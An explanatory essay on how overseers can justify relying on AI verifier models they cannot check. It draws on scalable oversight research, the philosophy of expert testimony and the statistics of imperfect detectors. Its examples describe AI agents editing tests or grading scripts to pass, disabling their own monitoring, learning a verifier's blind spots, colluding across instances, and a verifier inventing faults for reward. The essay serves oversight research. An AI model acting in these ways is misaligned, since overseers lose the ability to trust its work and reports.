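# When Overseers Must Trust Verification Tools They Cannot Check

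## What it means to rely on a verification tool you cannot check

A verification tool is anything people use to find out whether a claim, output or action is correct or acceptable. Examples include proof checkers, breathalysers, and AI models that read another AI model's work and mark parts of it as suspect. Overseers, the people or bodies that must decide whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable, increasingly depend on such models, often without being able to check them.

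AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Each task leaves a transcript, and a reviewer at a company that runs agents might be responsible for 10,000 of them. Some may record misconduct. For example, an agent told to make a program faster may have edited the test that measures its speed. At half an hour each, the transcripts would take 5,000 hours to read, well over two working years, so the reviewer reads a few dozen. A verifier model, an AI model that judges the output or conduct of another, goes through the rest and flags the ones it classifies as bad. For more than 9,900 transcripts, the reviewer sees only whether the verifier flagged them.

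The reviewer is invented, but the arrangement is close to current practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and a second automated investigation. Much of this automation is a response to the volume of AI output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself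 barely look at raw code anymore". They expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm human review long before its difficulty does.

An overseer may rely on a verification tool because there is too much material to check or because the material is too difficult. The reviewer could judge any single transcript, given half an hour. A different overseer might face a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and still be unable to judge it after a month. Both rely on the tool's flag, but spot checks only help the overseer who lacks time rather than knowledge.

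### Where a person comes in

Research on scalable oversight addresses this predicament. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The paper groups the proposed methods into families, three of which matter most here.

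In the simplest arrangement, assistance, a person questions an AI model in a chat, tests its answers for consistency, compares several replies to the same question, and then decides. Critique adds another model that points out possible faults in the work. The person uses its comments when grading the work, and grades the critic as well. Researchers have proposed stacking such helpers, so that graders trained at one level help train the graders at the next. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the resulting hierarchy "ultimately grounded in human judgement".

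In debate, a model argues both sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the argument, not solve the problem alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that supports this hope. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debates can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. That class is thought to be far larger than the set of problems a judge with limited computing power could decide unaided.

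All these methods assume that at some step a person can judge what they are shown. The judge in a debate need not know the answer but must be able to recognise a bad argument on reading it. Someone grading with a critic's help must be able to see a fault once the critic points it out. This assumption is far from secure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in four games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Bodkin's team found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

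The reviewer of the 10,000 transcripts can no longer take that step for nearly all of the work. The reviewer receives only a verdict, with no argument or fault to examine, so skill at reading transcripts doesn't help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the general point that a human check is only as strong as the layer the human can observe. If that layer is a column of flags, the reviewer can still ask whether to believe the flags, but the answer has to come from evidence about the verifier model rather than from the flags themselves.

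### Bare verdicts, inspectable evidence and certificates

How bad this is depends on what comes along with the verdict.

Sometimes an overseer receives a bare verdict, with nothing to support it. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking (when an agent raises its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task), prompts a model to read a transcript and return some reasoning and an estimate, from 0 to 100, of the probability that the user would want a flag. If the overseer receives only the number, or only a flag when the number exceeds a threshold, the verdict is bare. Activation probes and programs that score an essay for AI authorship also deliver bare verdicts.

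Passing on the reasoning may help less than expected. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review findings that a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached it, and that explanations optimised to sound plausible can mislead. They conclude that an explanation helps the user only to the extent that its content can be checked against the world. They call the goal "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user decides based on checks, without seeing inside the model.

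The monitor in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) comes closer to that goal. The experimenters number every command in a transcript, and the monitor must return the numbers of all the commands that carry out the hack, and no others. If the monitor returns 212, a reviewer can check whether the agent edited the grading script in that command, which takes about a minute instead of half an hour of reading. Critics that quote the faulty line and AI auditors that attach the offending passage to their reports also give the overseer evidence to inspect along with the verdict.

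This evidence can help a reviewer quickly spot a false alarm, but not a missed hack. When the monitor finds nothing wrong, it returns an empty list, so the reviewer has nothing to inspect. A missed hack stays hidden until someone reads the full transcript or the damage shows up elsewhere.

Random checks partly fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule drawn up by an AI model is free of conflicts. The schedule must satisfy *J* requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks one requirement uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*. This guarantee holds however capable the model is, because the organiser makes the random choice. But it is weak, so the organiser needs many checks to gain much confidence. The reviewer's guarantee is weaker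 still, because if only one of 10,000 transcripts is bad, a random sample of forty has a 0.4% chance of including it.

The strongest arrangement is a certificate, a piece of evidence that anyone can check with a simple, public procedure, without trusting whoever produced it. The standard example is a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables. Finding values that make the formula true can be extremely hard, but once an AI system provides them, anyone can substitute them into the formula and check that it is true. AI systems can also provide certificates for theorems, in the form of formal proofs that programs called proof assistants check line by line. In both cases, the overseer can rely on a result that passes the check even if they completely distrust the AI system.

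Certificates can settle only some questions, however. A set of values can show that a formula has a solution, but no single set of values can show that it has none. For many questions that overseers care about, such as whether an agent behaved acceptably throughout a transcript, nobody knows how to state formally what a certificate would have to establish. Cryptography can certify related facts, such as that a named program ran on a named file. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes audits of this type and acknowledges that they shift trust rather than eliminate it. The auditor no longer has to trust the company, but must still trust the cryptographic construction and the link between the proof and what it is supposed to be about.

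That link can fail without anyone noticing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a register of 3,413 public web addresses whose contents a provider had fingerprinted cryptographically. The provider had to exclude 82 because the reading program may have read only part of the contents, and in 74 of those the data stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the program's limit. The fingerprint of such a file is correct for the data that was read, and anyone could sign and verify it, but it doesn't cover anything after the cut.

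### What exactly the overseer cannot check

"I can't check this tool" may mean several things, and people who argue about reliance on AI often slide between them.

For an overseer, being unable to check a verification tool may mean not knowing how it works. A tool is opaque when its user cannot follow the steps from its input to its verdict. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, separates two sources of opacity. The first is the algorithm itself, which may have so many interacting parts that little can be said about why it behaves as it does. The second is human limits, which may prevent any person or group from working out which of those parts mattered for a given output. Publishing the verifier model's code and weights would not solve the second problem.

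"Cannot check" may instead mean that the overseer cannot tell whether a particular verdict is right. The reviewer could tell with enough time, but someone supervising mathematics beyond their training may not be able to tell at all.

The overseer may also not know how often the tool is right overall. Sometimes they can find this out even if they can't understand how the tool works or check its individual verdicts. Durán's comparison is the microscope, whose users rely on the optics behind its construction, on calibration, and on a community competent to accept or reject an observation. Someone who can't explain how a lens works can still learn from this record that the microscope is worth relying on. For a verifier model, the simplest equivalent is a test on cases with known answers.

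Suppose that specialists have read 500 of the transcripts in full and determined which are bad. Their findings are the ground truth, the correct answers for scoring the tool. The detection rate is the share of bad transcripts that the verifier model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable transcripts that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are bad. When the base rate is low, most flags may fall on acceptable work even if the false-positive rate is also low. Overall accuracy can hide a low detection rate, because if one transcript in a hundred is bad, a tool that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

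Careful evaluations therefore report detection rates and false-alarm rates separately. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) scored monitors on the share of exploit attempts they caught and, separately, on how often they raised false alarms over honest work. It split the honest work into successes and failures, since a monitor may well mistake incompetence for cheating, and its main criterion allowed false alarms on at most 20% of the honest failures. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) shows how such figures can be used. It tested an AI judge on answers prepared in advance to be good, subtly wrong or vague. On criteria that deduct marks for specific errors, the judge wrongly penalised 39% of clean answers, so the developers stopped using those criteria to decide which answers pass. They could do this without knowing what inside the judge caused the fault, beyond a tendency to see errors of omission.

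An overseer can rely on a tool's overall rate only as far as the ground truth and the choice of test cases allow. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, but Durán argues that no such score could justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. The labels recorded whom the authorities had convicted or were looking for, so the score measured agreement with those records.

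Choosing test cases for a verifier model raises a difficulty that microscopes do not have. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers judge model-based checkers by average performance, which can hide systematic failures. For example, AI judges agree well with people overall but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Unlike bacteria under a microscope, an AI agent under training or observation might learn what the verifier misses, and the verifier's average over last month's transcripts would then overstate its success on next month's. Zhang's team would accept an AI checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim had a bound that held for every strategy the other side could adopt. A trial on 500 transcripts cannot establish such a bound. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that many monitoring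 techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

### Who checks the checker

The obvious response to an untrusted verifier model is to build another tool that checks it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this while developing a system for mathematical proofs. The developers trained a verifier to predict the marks that experts would give to a proof, but found that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right mark while inventing faults. Anyone who judged the verifier by its marks alone would have thought it reliable, and could then have followed its comments in search of errors that did not exist. The developers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to assess whether the reported faults were real and whether they justified the mark.

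The meta-verifier is also a trained model, so the doubt about the verifier applies to it too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who guards the guards to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Measuring a verifier's performance doesn't automatically remove the doubt. The 39% figure for the AI judge came from a procedure in which a stronger model scored the same answers and a third model settled the disagreements, so anyone who relies on the figure also relies on those models.

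Extra checkers also add less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander work this out for an agent and an AI auditor. Suppose each misses a given fault one time in ten. Both miss it one time in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if their misses coincide perfectly, the same as with no auditor. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, no number of auditors is worth more than two independent ones. Models of the same family are prone to shared errors, which is one reason to run the auditor on a different model from the agent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that a model may favour its own output and that instances of one model may collude. Even a different model will share some errors with the agent's, because reviewers with nothing in common still tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

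A chain of checkers has to end somewhere, and it can end at a certificate, a trial on cases with known answers, or a person who can redo the check. DeepSeek's chain ended at marks that human experts had given. The reviewer's chain could end at the few dozen transcripts that someone reads, provided the reviewer draws some from the unflagged pile. If the chain reaches none of these, the overseer is trusting the last tool without any check on it, and adding another tool will not change that.

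## Philosophical arguments about relying on what one cannot verify

Philosophers studied this problem in relation to human experts decades before verifier models existed. Most of what an ordinary adult believes about medicine, physics or car engines rests on what other people have found out. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because of another person's reasons, which one does not have or could not assess. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such beliefs can be rational.

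### Believing on someone else's reasons

In Hardwig's argument, an expert has investigated a claim, such as that a certain drug does not cure cancer, and has evidence for it. A layperson has not investigated the claim, lacks the training to do so, and could not judge the evidence or perhaps even understand it. But the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, because the expert works in the field and is known to have done the studies. Hardwig concludes that the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim too.

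That last step carries the weight, and Hardwig defends it by its alternative. If believing on an expert's reasons were irrational, then most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. Worse, the more a culture discovered, the less rational its members would become, since each would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but

 it shows only that some dependence on experts must be rational. It does not tell anyone which experts deserve it, or whether a machine can take the expert's place.

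Hardwig goes further and concludes that rationality sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is good. The layperson therefore has no sound basis for overruling the expert, unless there are signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such signs matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument themselves.

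Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reports an experiment on charmed particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the physicists know the result only as a community.

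In that experiment, though, someone could account for each part of the work. Hardwig insists that the "chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with someone who has the evidence.

It is unclear whether a chain that ends at a verifier model meets this condition. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a well-known image classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves. It relied on the snow in the background, not the animals, so it could classify a picture correctly without a reason that a zoologist would accept. A verifier model might likewise flag transcripts because they are long or full of error messages, if the bad transcripts in its training data happened to have those features. On Hardwig's account, an overseer would need grounds to think that the flags depend on the misconduct itself.

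### Whether a verdict is evidence

Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert's claim are evidence only that the expert knows what they are talking about, not that the claim is true. On his account, the case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson learns that the expert has evidence for it than it was before. Other philosophers have found this view hard to accept.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it. Almassi argues that when a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim, the layperson has evidence that the claim is true. *Evidence of Expert's Evidence Is Evidence* (2015) reaches a similar result using a probability theorem about when support passes along a chain, here from testimony to the expert's evidence to the claim.

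The reviewer's flags show why this view is attractive. Suppose one transcript in a hundred is bad, and a verifier model flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the acceptable ones. A flag then raises the probability that a transcript is bad from 1% to about 15%. If evidence is whatever ought to change one's confidence in a claim, the flag is evidence, even though the reviewer does not know what caused it.

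Hardwig anticipated the objection that a layperson who merely trusts one of two experts with conflicting evidence adds nothing to that expert's side. This is true of the debate between the experts, but the layperson still has to decide what to believe, and the expert's testimony counts for that purpose. Hardwig also says that most of the argument holds even if one grants only that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

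An overseer who treats a tool's verdict as evidence can weigh it against other evidence, including their own reading of a flagged transcript. How much the verdict should count depends on the tool's detection and false-positive rates. Hardwig's advice to defer fits an overseer who could never judge the material, but not one who could judge it with more time.

### Goldman's five sources, applied to a detector

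In a later paper, Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it need not be. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think that the expert's are good, or better than a rival's. For example, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed might believe a nearby speaker's descriptions of the passing traffic. If they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded, they have reason to stop believing the descriptions, even if they know nothing about cars.

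Overseers can similarly find out whether a verifier model received the whole transcript or only the part that fit into its input, even if they know nothing about how the model processes text.

Goldman focuses on a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A detector that outputs only a score does badly on the first two and better on the rest.

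A novice can sometimes follow an expert's argument and accept its conclusion directly, though this is rare when the premises are technical. A novice can also judge experts by how they handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice cannot assess the answers. AI debate gives its judge this second kind of evidence, while a bare score gives neither kind. A verifier model that writes out reasons provides some evidence, but Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. Language models write fluently on nearly everything, so an overseer can learn very little from their fluency.

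Agreement from other experts seems more promising, since an overseer can easily run a second detector, but Goldman argues that agreement does not always add evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the agreement of ten thousand of them adds no support for the guru's claims, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

The proof is short. Let *X* and *Y* be two detectors that have both flagged a transcript. How strongly the two flags together favour "bad" over "acceptable" depends on this ratio:

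P(*X* and *Y* flag | bad) / P(*X* and *Y* flag | acceptable) = [P(*X* flags | bad) / P(*X* flags | acceptable)] × [P(*Y* flags | *X* flags, bad) / P(*Y* flags | *X* flags, acceptable)]

With the rates above, the first factor is 90/5, or 18. If *Y* always copies *X*, the second factor is 1/1, so the ratio stays at 18. The same is true if *Y* repeats only 80% of *X*'s flags, as long as it repeats correct and false ones equally often, because the second factor is then 0.8/0.8. *Y* raises the ratio only if it is more likely to repeat *X*'s correct flags than *X*'s false alarms. If it repeats 95% of the correct flags and 50% of the false alarms, the ratio rises to about 34. If *Y* has the same rates as *X* and its errors are unrelated to *X*'s, the ratio reaches 324.

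A novice who wants to judge a claim by how many experts agree with it needs some reason to believe that the experts are at least partly independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume independence until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because experts in one field so often share teachers and influences. His objection is stronger for detectors built on the same base model or trained on the same labelled examples. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having different perspectives, and values both. Two detectors that run on separate computers without access to each other's output are independent in the first sense, but they may have learned to look for the same things and so may make the same errors.

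Goldman's third source of evidence is appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials. Judges rely on such appraisals when they decide which scientific witnesses a jury may hear. For a detector, the equivalent is an audit or an evaluation by an outside laboratory. An evaluator can score a tool without understanding it, so this source is available even when the tool is opaque. But the evaluator, like the overseer, needs some basis for judging the tool. Goldman allows that novices may reasonably extend some trust to people trained by a proven expert. Extending trust in this way from one version of a verifier model to the next is risky, because models with the same test scores can behave very differently in use.

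An expert's interests and biases are often the easiest things for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that sells a detector has a similar financial interest, as does a developer that evaluates its own product. An overseer can ask who chose the test cases and who would lose money if the detector failed. Goldman considers biases shared by a whole field more serious because outsiders can hardly see them. If every laboratory trained its verifiers on the same mistaken idea of misconduct, comparing laboratories would not reveal the mistake.

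### Track records

Goldman thinks the fifth source may be the best. He answers the obvious objection, that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answers cannot score them either, by arguing that a novice may be able to check a statement at one time but not at another. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right, or a mechanic whose repairs work, must have some way of knowing that other people lack.

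This argument doesn't require the expert to explain anything, so it also applies to opaque tools. When a tool flags an agent for rigging a speed test, the flag is in effect a prediction that the program will be slow in ordinary use, which a user can eventually check.

The case is weaker for detectors, however, because they can more easily be right by chance. Goldman's examples are persuasive partly because a guess would almost certainly fail. A doctor has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had indefinitely many possible sequences of steps. A detector often has only two possible answers, so an overseer needs a much longer record of correct answers before treating it as strong evidence. A few correct answers are better evidence when a monitor has to identify the offending commands among hundreds, since it is less likely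 to guess them.

The other difficulty is that a novice can never check the answers to some questions. Anyone can check an eclipse prediction when the date arrives, but if a detector clears a deceptive model and the deception succeeds, the mistake may never become visible. This lack of ground truth is a central problem in testing AI lie detectors. Goldman admits that even with human experts, a novice can only occasionally obtain an expert's track record, and that a juror has no chance to look for one.

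### Processes that nobody can follow

Hardwig and Goldman wrote about people who could, in principle, explain themselves to other specialists. The philosopher Paul Humphreys saw that computers had changed this. In his 2009 definition, which Durán quotes, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element that matters for justifying the result. This opacity may be temporary, because people can learn. A process is essentially opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements.

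Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which he compared with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can judge each step of a proof, but no human can do this for the billions of steps in a simulation. In an earlier book he attributed the difficulty to speed, arguing that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step.

Neural networks are also opaque in a way that slowing them down would not fix. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that anyone with a trained network's file can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. They still cannot say what rule the numbers implement, or when that rule will fail. Scientists who build a simulation choose its equations and the methods for solving them, so they know what the unexamined steps are supposed to do. A network's function is instead found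 by the training procedure, and there may be no high-level rule that describes it.

### Computational reliabilism

Humphreys concluded that computational science must give up insisting on transparency and find its justification elsewhere. In 2018, Durán and Formanek proposed an alternative called computational reliabilism. It adapts Goldman's 1979 idea that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Under computational reliabilism, as Durán later put it, an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable.

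Accuracy figures are only part of the case for calling an algorithm reliable, and each source of support must itself be reliable. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, lists the sources that Durán and Formanek named: verification and validation methods, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Durán has since extended the framework to machine learning, with indicators that include formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of experts and the culture of a research field.

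A developer could realistically assemble such a file for a verifier model. It would contain scores against expert labels, results on reworded and reordered transcripts, a log of past failures, and the judgement of people who know how agents cheat.

Humphreys raised an objection to this approach that Durán takes seriously. Suppose a face-recognition program has identified the right suspect every time, and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys held that an error this bad can be grounds for no longer calling the program reliable, because the quality of a tool's mistakes matters as well as their number. A verifier model that judged 9,999 transcripts correctly and wrongly cleared one in which an agent had disabled its own monitoring would be highly accurate but might still be unfit for its job.

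Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which ended about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came partly from the Ariane 4 and had worked on every earlier flight and in testing. But the new rocket flew differently, and a number for its horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the program allotted to it. The software's past success was the wrong kind of support for using it on the Ariane 5. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have caught the fault.

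This reply works better as a defense of the theory than as help for a user. Investigators could identify the missing check after the rocket broke up, but an overseer must know in advance which checks a verifier model needs.

Durán also notes that the damage from a rare error depends on what other evidence people have. A forensic expert can tolerate an occasional wrong match when DNA evidence will settle the matter, but not when the algorithm is the main source of evidence. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts. Hardwig had already distinguished rational belief from knowledge, which seems to require better reasons. An overseer might accept a flag as a reason to open a transcript but need more evidence before dismissing a researcher or releasing a model.

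### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but denies that a good test score provides that justification. Developers usually test a network on examples drawn at random from the same source as its training data, so a good score shows how the network will perform on more data from that source. In use, the inputs may come from elsewhere, and in many fields extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Training can also yield many networks that have equally good test scores but behave differently in practice, and because the networks are opaque, nobody can identify the reliable ones by inspecting them.

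A defender of verifier models might point out that people trusted some scientific instruments long before they understood them. Alchemists, for example, used litmus without any concept of pH. Duede answers that a physical process connected the litmus to the acid, so users could rely on it once they had established by experiment the conditions under which it worked. Other instruments, such as simulations, rest on principles that scientists know and can defend. A neural network has neither kind of support, because its output comes from a learned function that no law of nature ties to the world and no accepted theory explains.

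The contrast may be less sharp than Duede makes it. A trained network is as fixed as a strip of litmus, and a developer can establish by experiment where it works. The difference is in how far one can safely generalise from the experiments. A thermometer that reads correctly at 20 and 22 degrees will not be far off at 21, but one cannot count on the same regularity in image classifiers. Koskinen describes a small, round, garishly coloured patch that researchers designed in 2018. When they placed it in a scene, classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, regardless of the other objects in it or the camera angle. Ordinary test images would not have revealed this weakness.

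Duede also does not think a network can count as an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can assess. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could assess them. Techniques that show which parts of an input affected the output do not supply those reasons. They estimate how the output would change if the input changed a little, and the user must guess the rest, which is not how people evaluate a colleague's argument.

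Duede concludes that reliance on AI needs a new kind of justification, and expects it to come from experiments on the networks themselves. The paper does not work out the details. For a verifier model, testers would do more than score it on held-out transcripts. They would alter a transcript in controlled ways, by removing the misconduct and leaving everything else in place, or by adding harmless features that often accompany misconduct, and check whether the model's flag depended on the misconduct.

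### Who answers for the tool

Koskinen argues that even a perfect test record does not supply the trust between scientists that many philosophers of science think research depends on. They hold that trust is more than reliance, since a climber may be disappointed by a rope that snaps but can be betrayed only by a person. When scientists use an instrument they do not understand, they trust its designers to have followed proper procedures and to answer for the result, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

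Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails with an essentially opaque system. The developers do not understand how the system reaches its results, so none of them can take full, informed responsibility for it. Responsibility matters partly because tools embody value judgements. Whoever sets a verifier model's threshold decides how many false accusations to accept in order to catch one more offence. A developer can take responsibility for that decision, but training may also have determined which kinds of misconduct the model treats as serious, without anyone having decided it.

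One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist accountable for what it does. Koskinen considers a version that requires the human to at least be able to respond if something goes wrong. But while a scientist will notice when a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, they may well miss an equally serious error that looks plausible. A reviewer watching a stream of flags may miss such errors too, so "a human is monitoring the monitor" is a weak assurance.

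Critics may object that science manages well enough with human minds, which are also opaque. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept a colleague's unseen thought processes as justification. The colleague must supply an argument that others can examine, however the idea arose. Koskinen therefore accepts that an opaque system may suggest a hypothesis if the justification comes separately. For example, if a monitor identifies a command and a reviewer confirms that the command altered the grading script, the command itself is the evidence for the accusation, so the monitor's opacity does no harm.

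Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that Koskinen asks for too much. Scientists can rely on an opaque system without anyone understanding all that it learned in training, as long as experiments have convincingly established that it is reliable in the given context and trustworthy researchers carried out the tests properly. On this view, people are still accountable, but for the testing rather than the system's inner workings.

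Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its accuracy was shown in a long-running competition where entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and assessors judge the predictions without knowing who made them. Many of AlphaFold2's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the experimental structures. Biologists could accept this result without knowing how the network had arrived at any of its predictions.

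Zakharova (2024) points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers have not tested most of AlphaFold's predictions. They take these predictions at face value for further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and experiments come much later. This is compatible with Ortmann's view if the untested proteins resemble the tested ones closely enough for AlphaFold's record to apply to them too. Much therefore depends on what the phrase "in the given context" covers.

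On this point I find Ortmann's position the more workable for overseers,

 because it asks for something that people can actually supply: a trial on material like that which the tool will meet in use, run by named testers who would have to answer for a careless one. But AlphaFold2 had advantages that a verifier model lacks. Its assessors could compare each prediction with a structure that a laboratory had determined independently, and proteins do not change shape to exploit a predictor's weak spots, as AI agents might learn to do with a verifier's. Testers of a verifier model often have only other people's opinions, or another model's, to compare its verdicts with.

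## What statistics can show about a detector when the right answers are unknown

Testers who lack ground truth can still count how many transcripts a verifier model flags. They can also run other tools on the same transcripts and count how often the tools agree. Statisticians have studied such counts for decades, mostly in medicine and veterinary science, where a disease may have several imperfect tests and no perfect one.

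### What one flag is worth

Suppose that 1% of the reviewer's 10,000 transcripts are bad, and that the verifier model has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right. With *p* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

P(bad | flag) = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

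The same tool does much better or worse at other base rates:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 2 |

As a developer trains agents to behave better, a growing share of flags will therefore be false, even if the verifier model stays the same. A 14% chance that a flagged transcript is bad is still useful for deciding what to read, since 575 transcripts picked at random would include only about six bad ones.

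*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) gives an example based on a British legal case. One of 118 cattle tests positive for bovine tuberculosis in a region where the disease is rare, and government policy then calls for a blood test on the rest of the herd. The blood test has a detection rate of 90.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, but with a base rate just under 1%, an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected.

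The reviewer does not know the base rate, but can work back to it from the share of transcripts flagged if *d* and *f* are known:

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here the estimated base rate is (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 1%. Because nearly all the flags are false alarms, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes this estimate a lot. If the reviewer believes that rate is 6% instead of 5%, the formula gives a negative base rate. Lewis and Torgerson point out that an impossible answer means the assumed rates are wrong for the population being tested. A smaller error would give a wrong but plausible estimate, which wouldn't alert the reviewer to the problem.

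It is worse to report the share of transcripts flagged as the share that are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives, for AI judges, when this figure is too high and when it is too low. For the reviewer's tool, it is too high when fewer than 20% of transcripts are bad and too low when more than 20% are. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to set a pass mark. If a developer requires that fewer than 1% of transcripts be bad, a tester should compare the share flagged with 5.75% rather than 1%.

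These corrections all depend on *d* and *f*, which testers normally estimate from cases with known answers. Lewis and Torgerson stress that the rates describe a test in a particular population, so a manufacturer's figures may not hold in another.

### When agreement between two tools is evidence

Suppose the reviewer adds another detector with the same rates. Each detector misses 20% of bad transcripts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, both miss

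0.04 + 0.16*r*

of the bad transcripts. That is 12% at *r* = 0.5, three times as many as under independence.

Two good detectors will agree more often than chance because both respond to misconduct, so the independence that matters here is conditional. Two detectors are conditionally independent if, among bad transcripts, knowing whether one flagged a transcript doesn't help predict whether the other did, and the same holds among acceptable transcripts.

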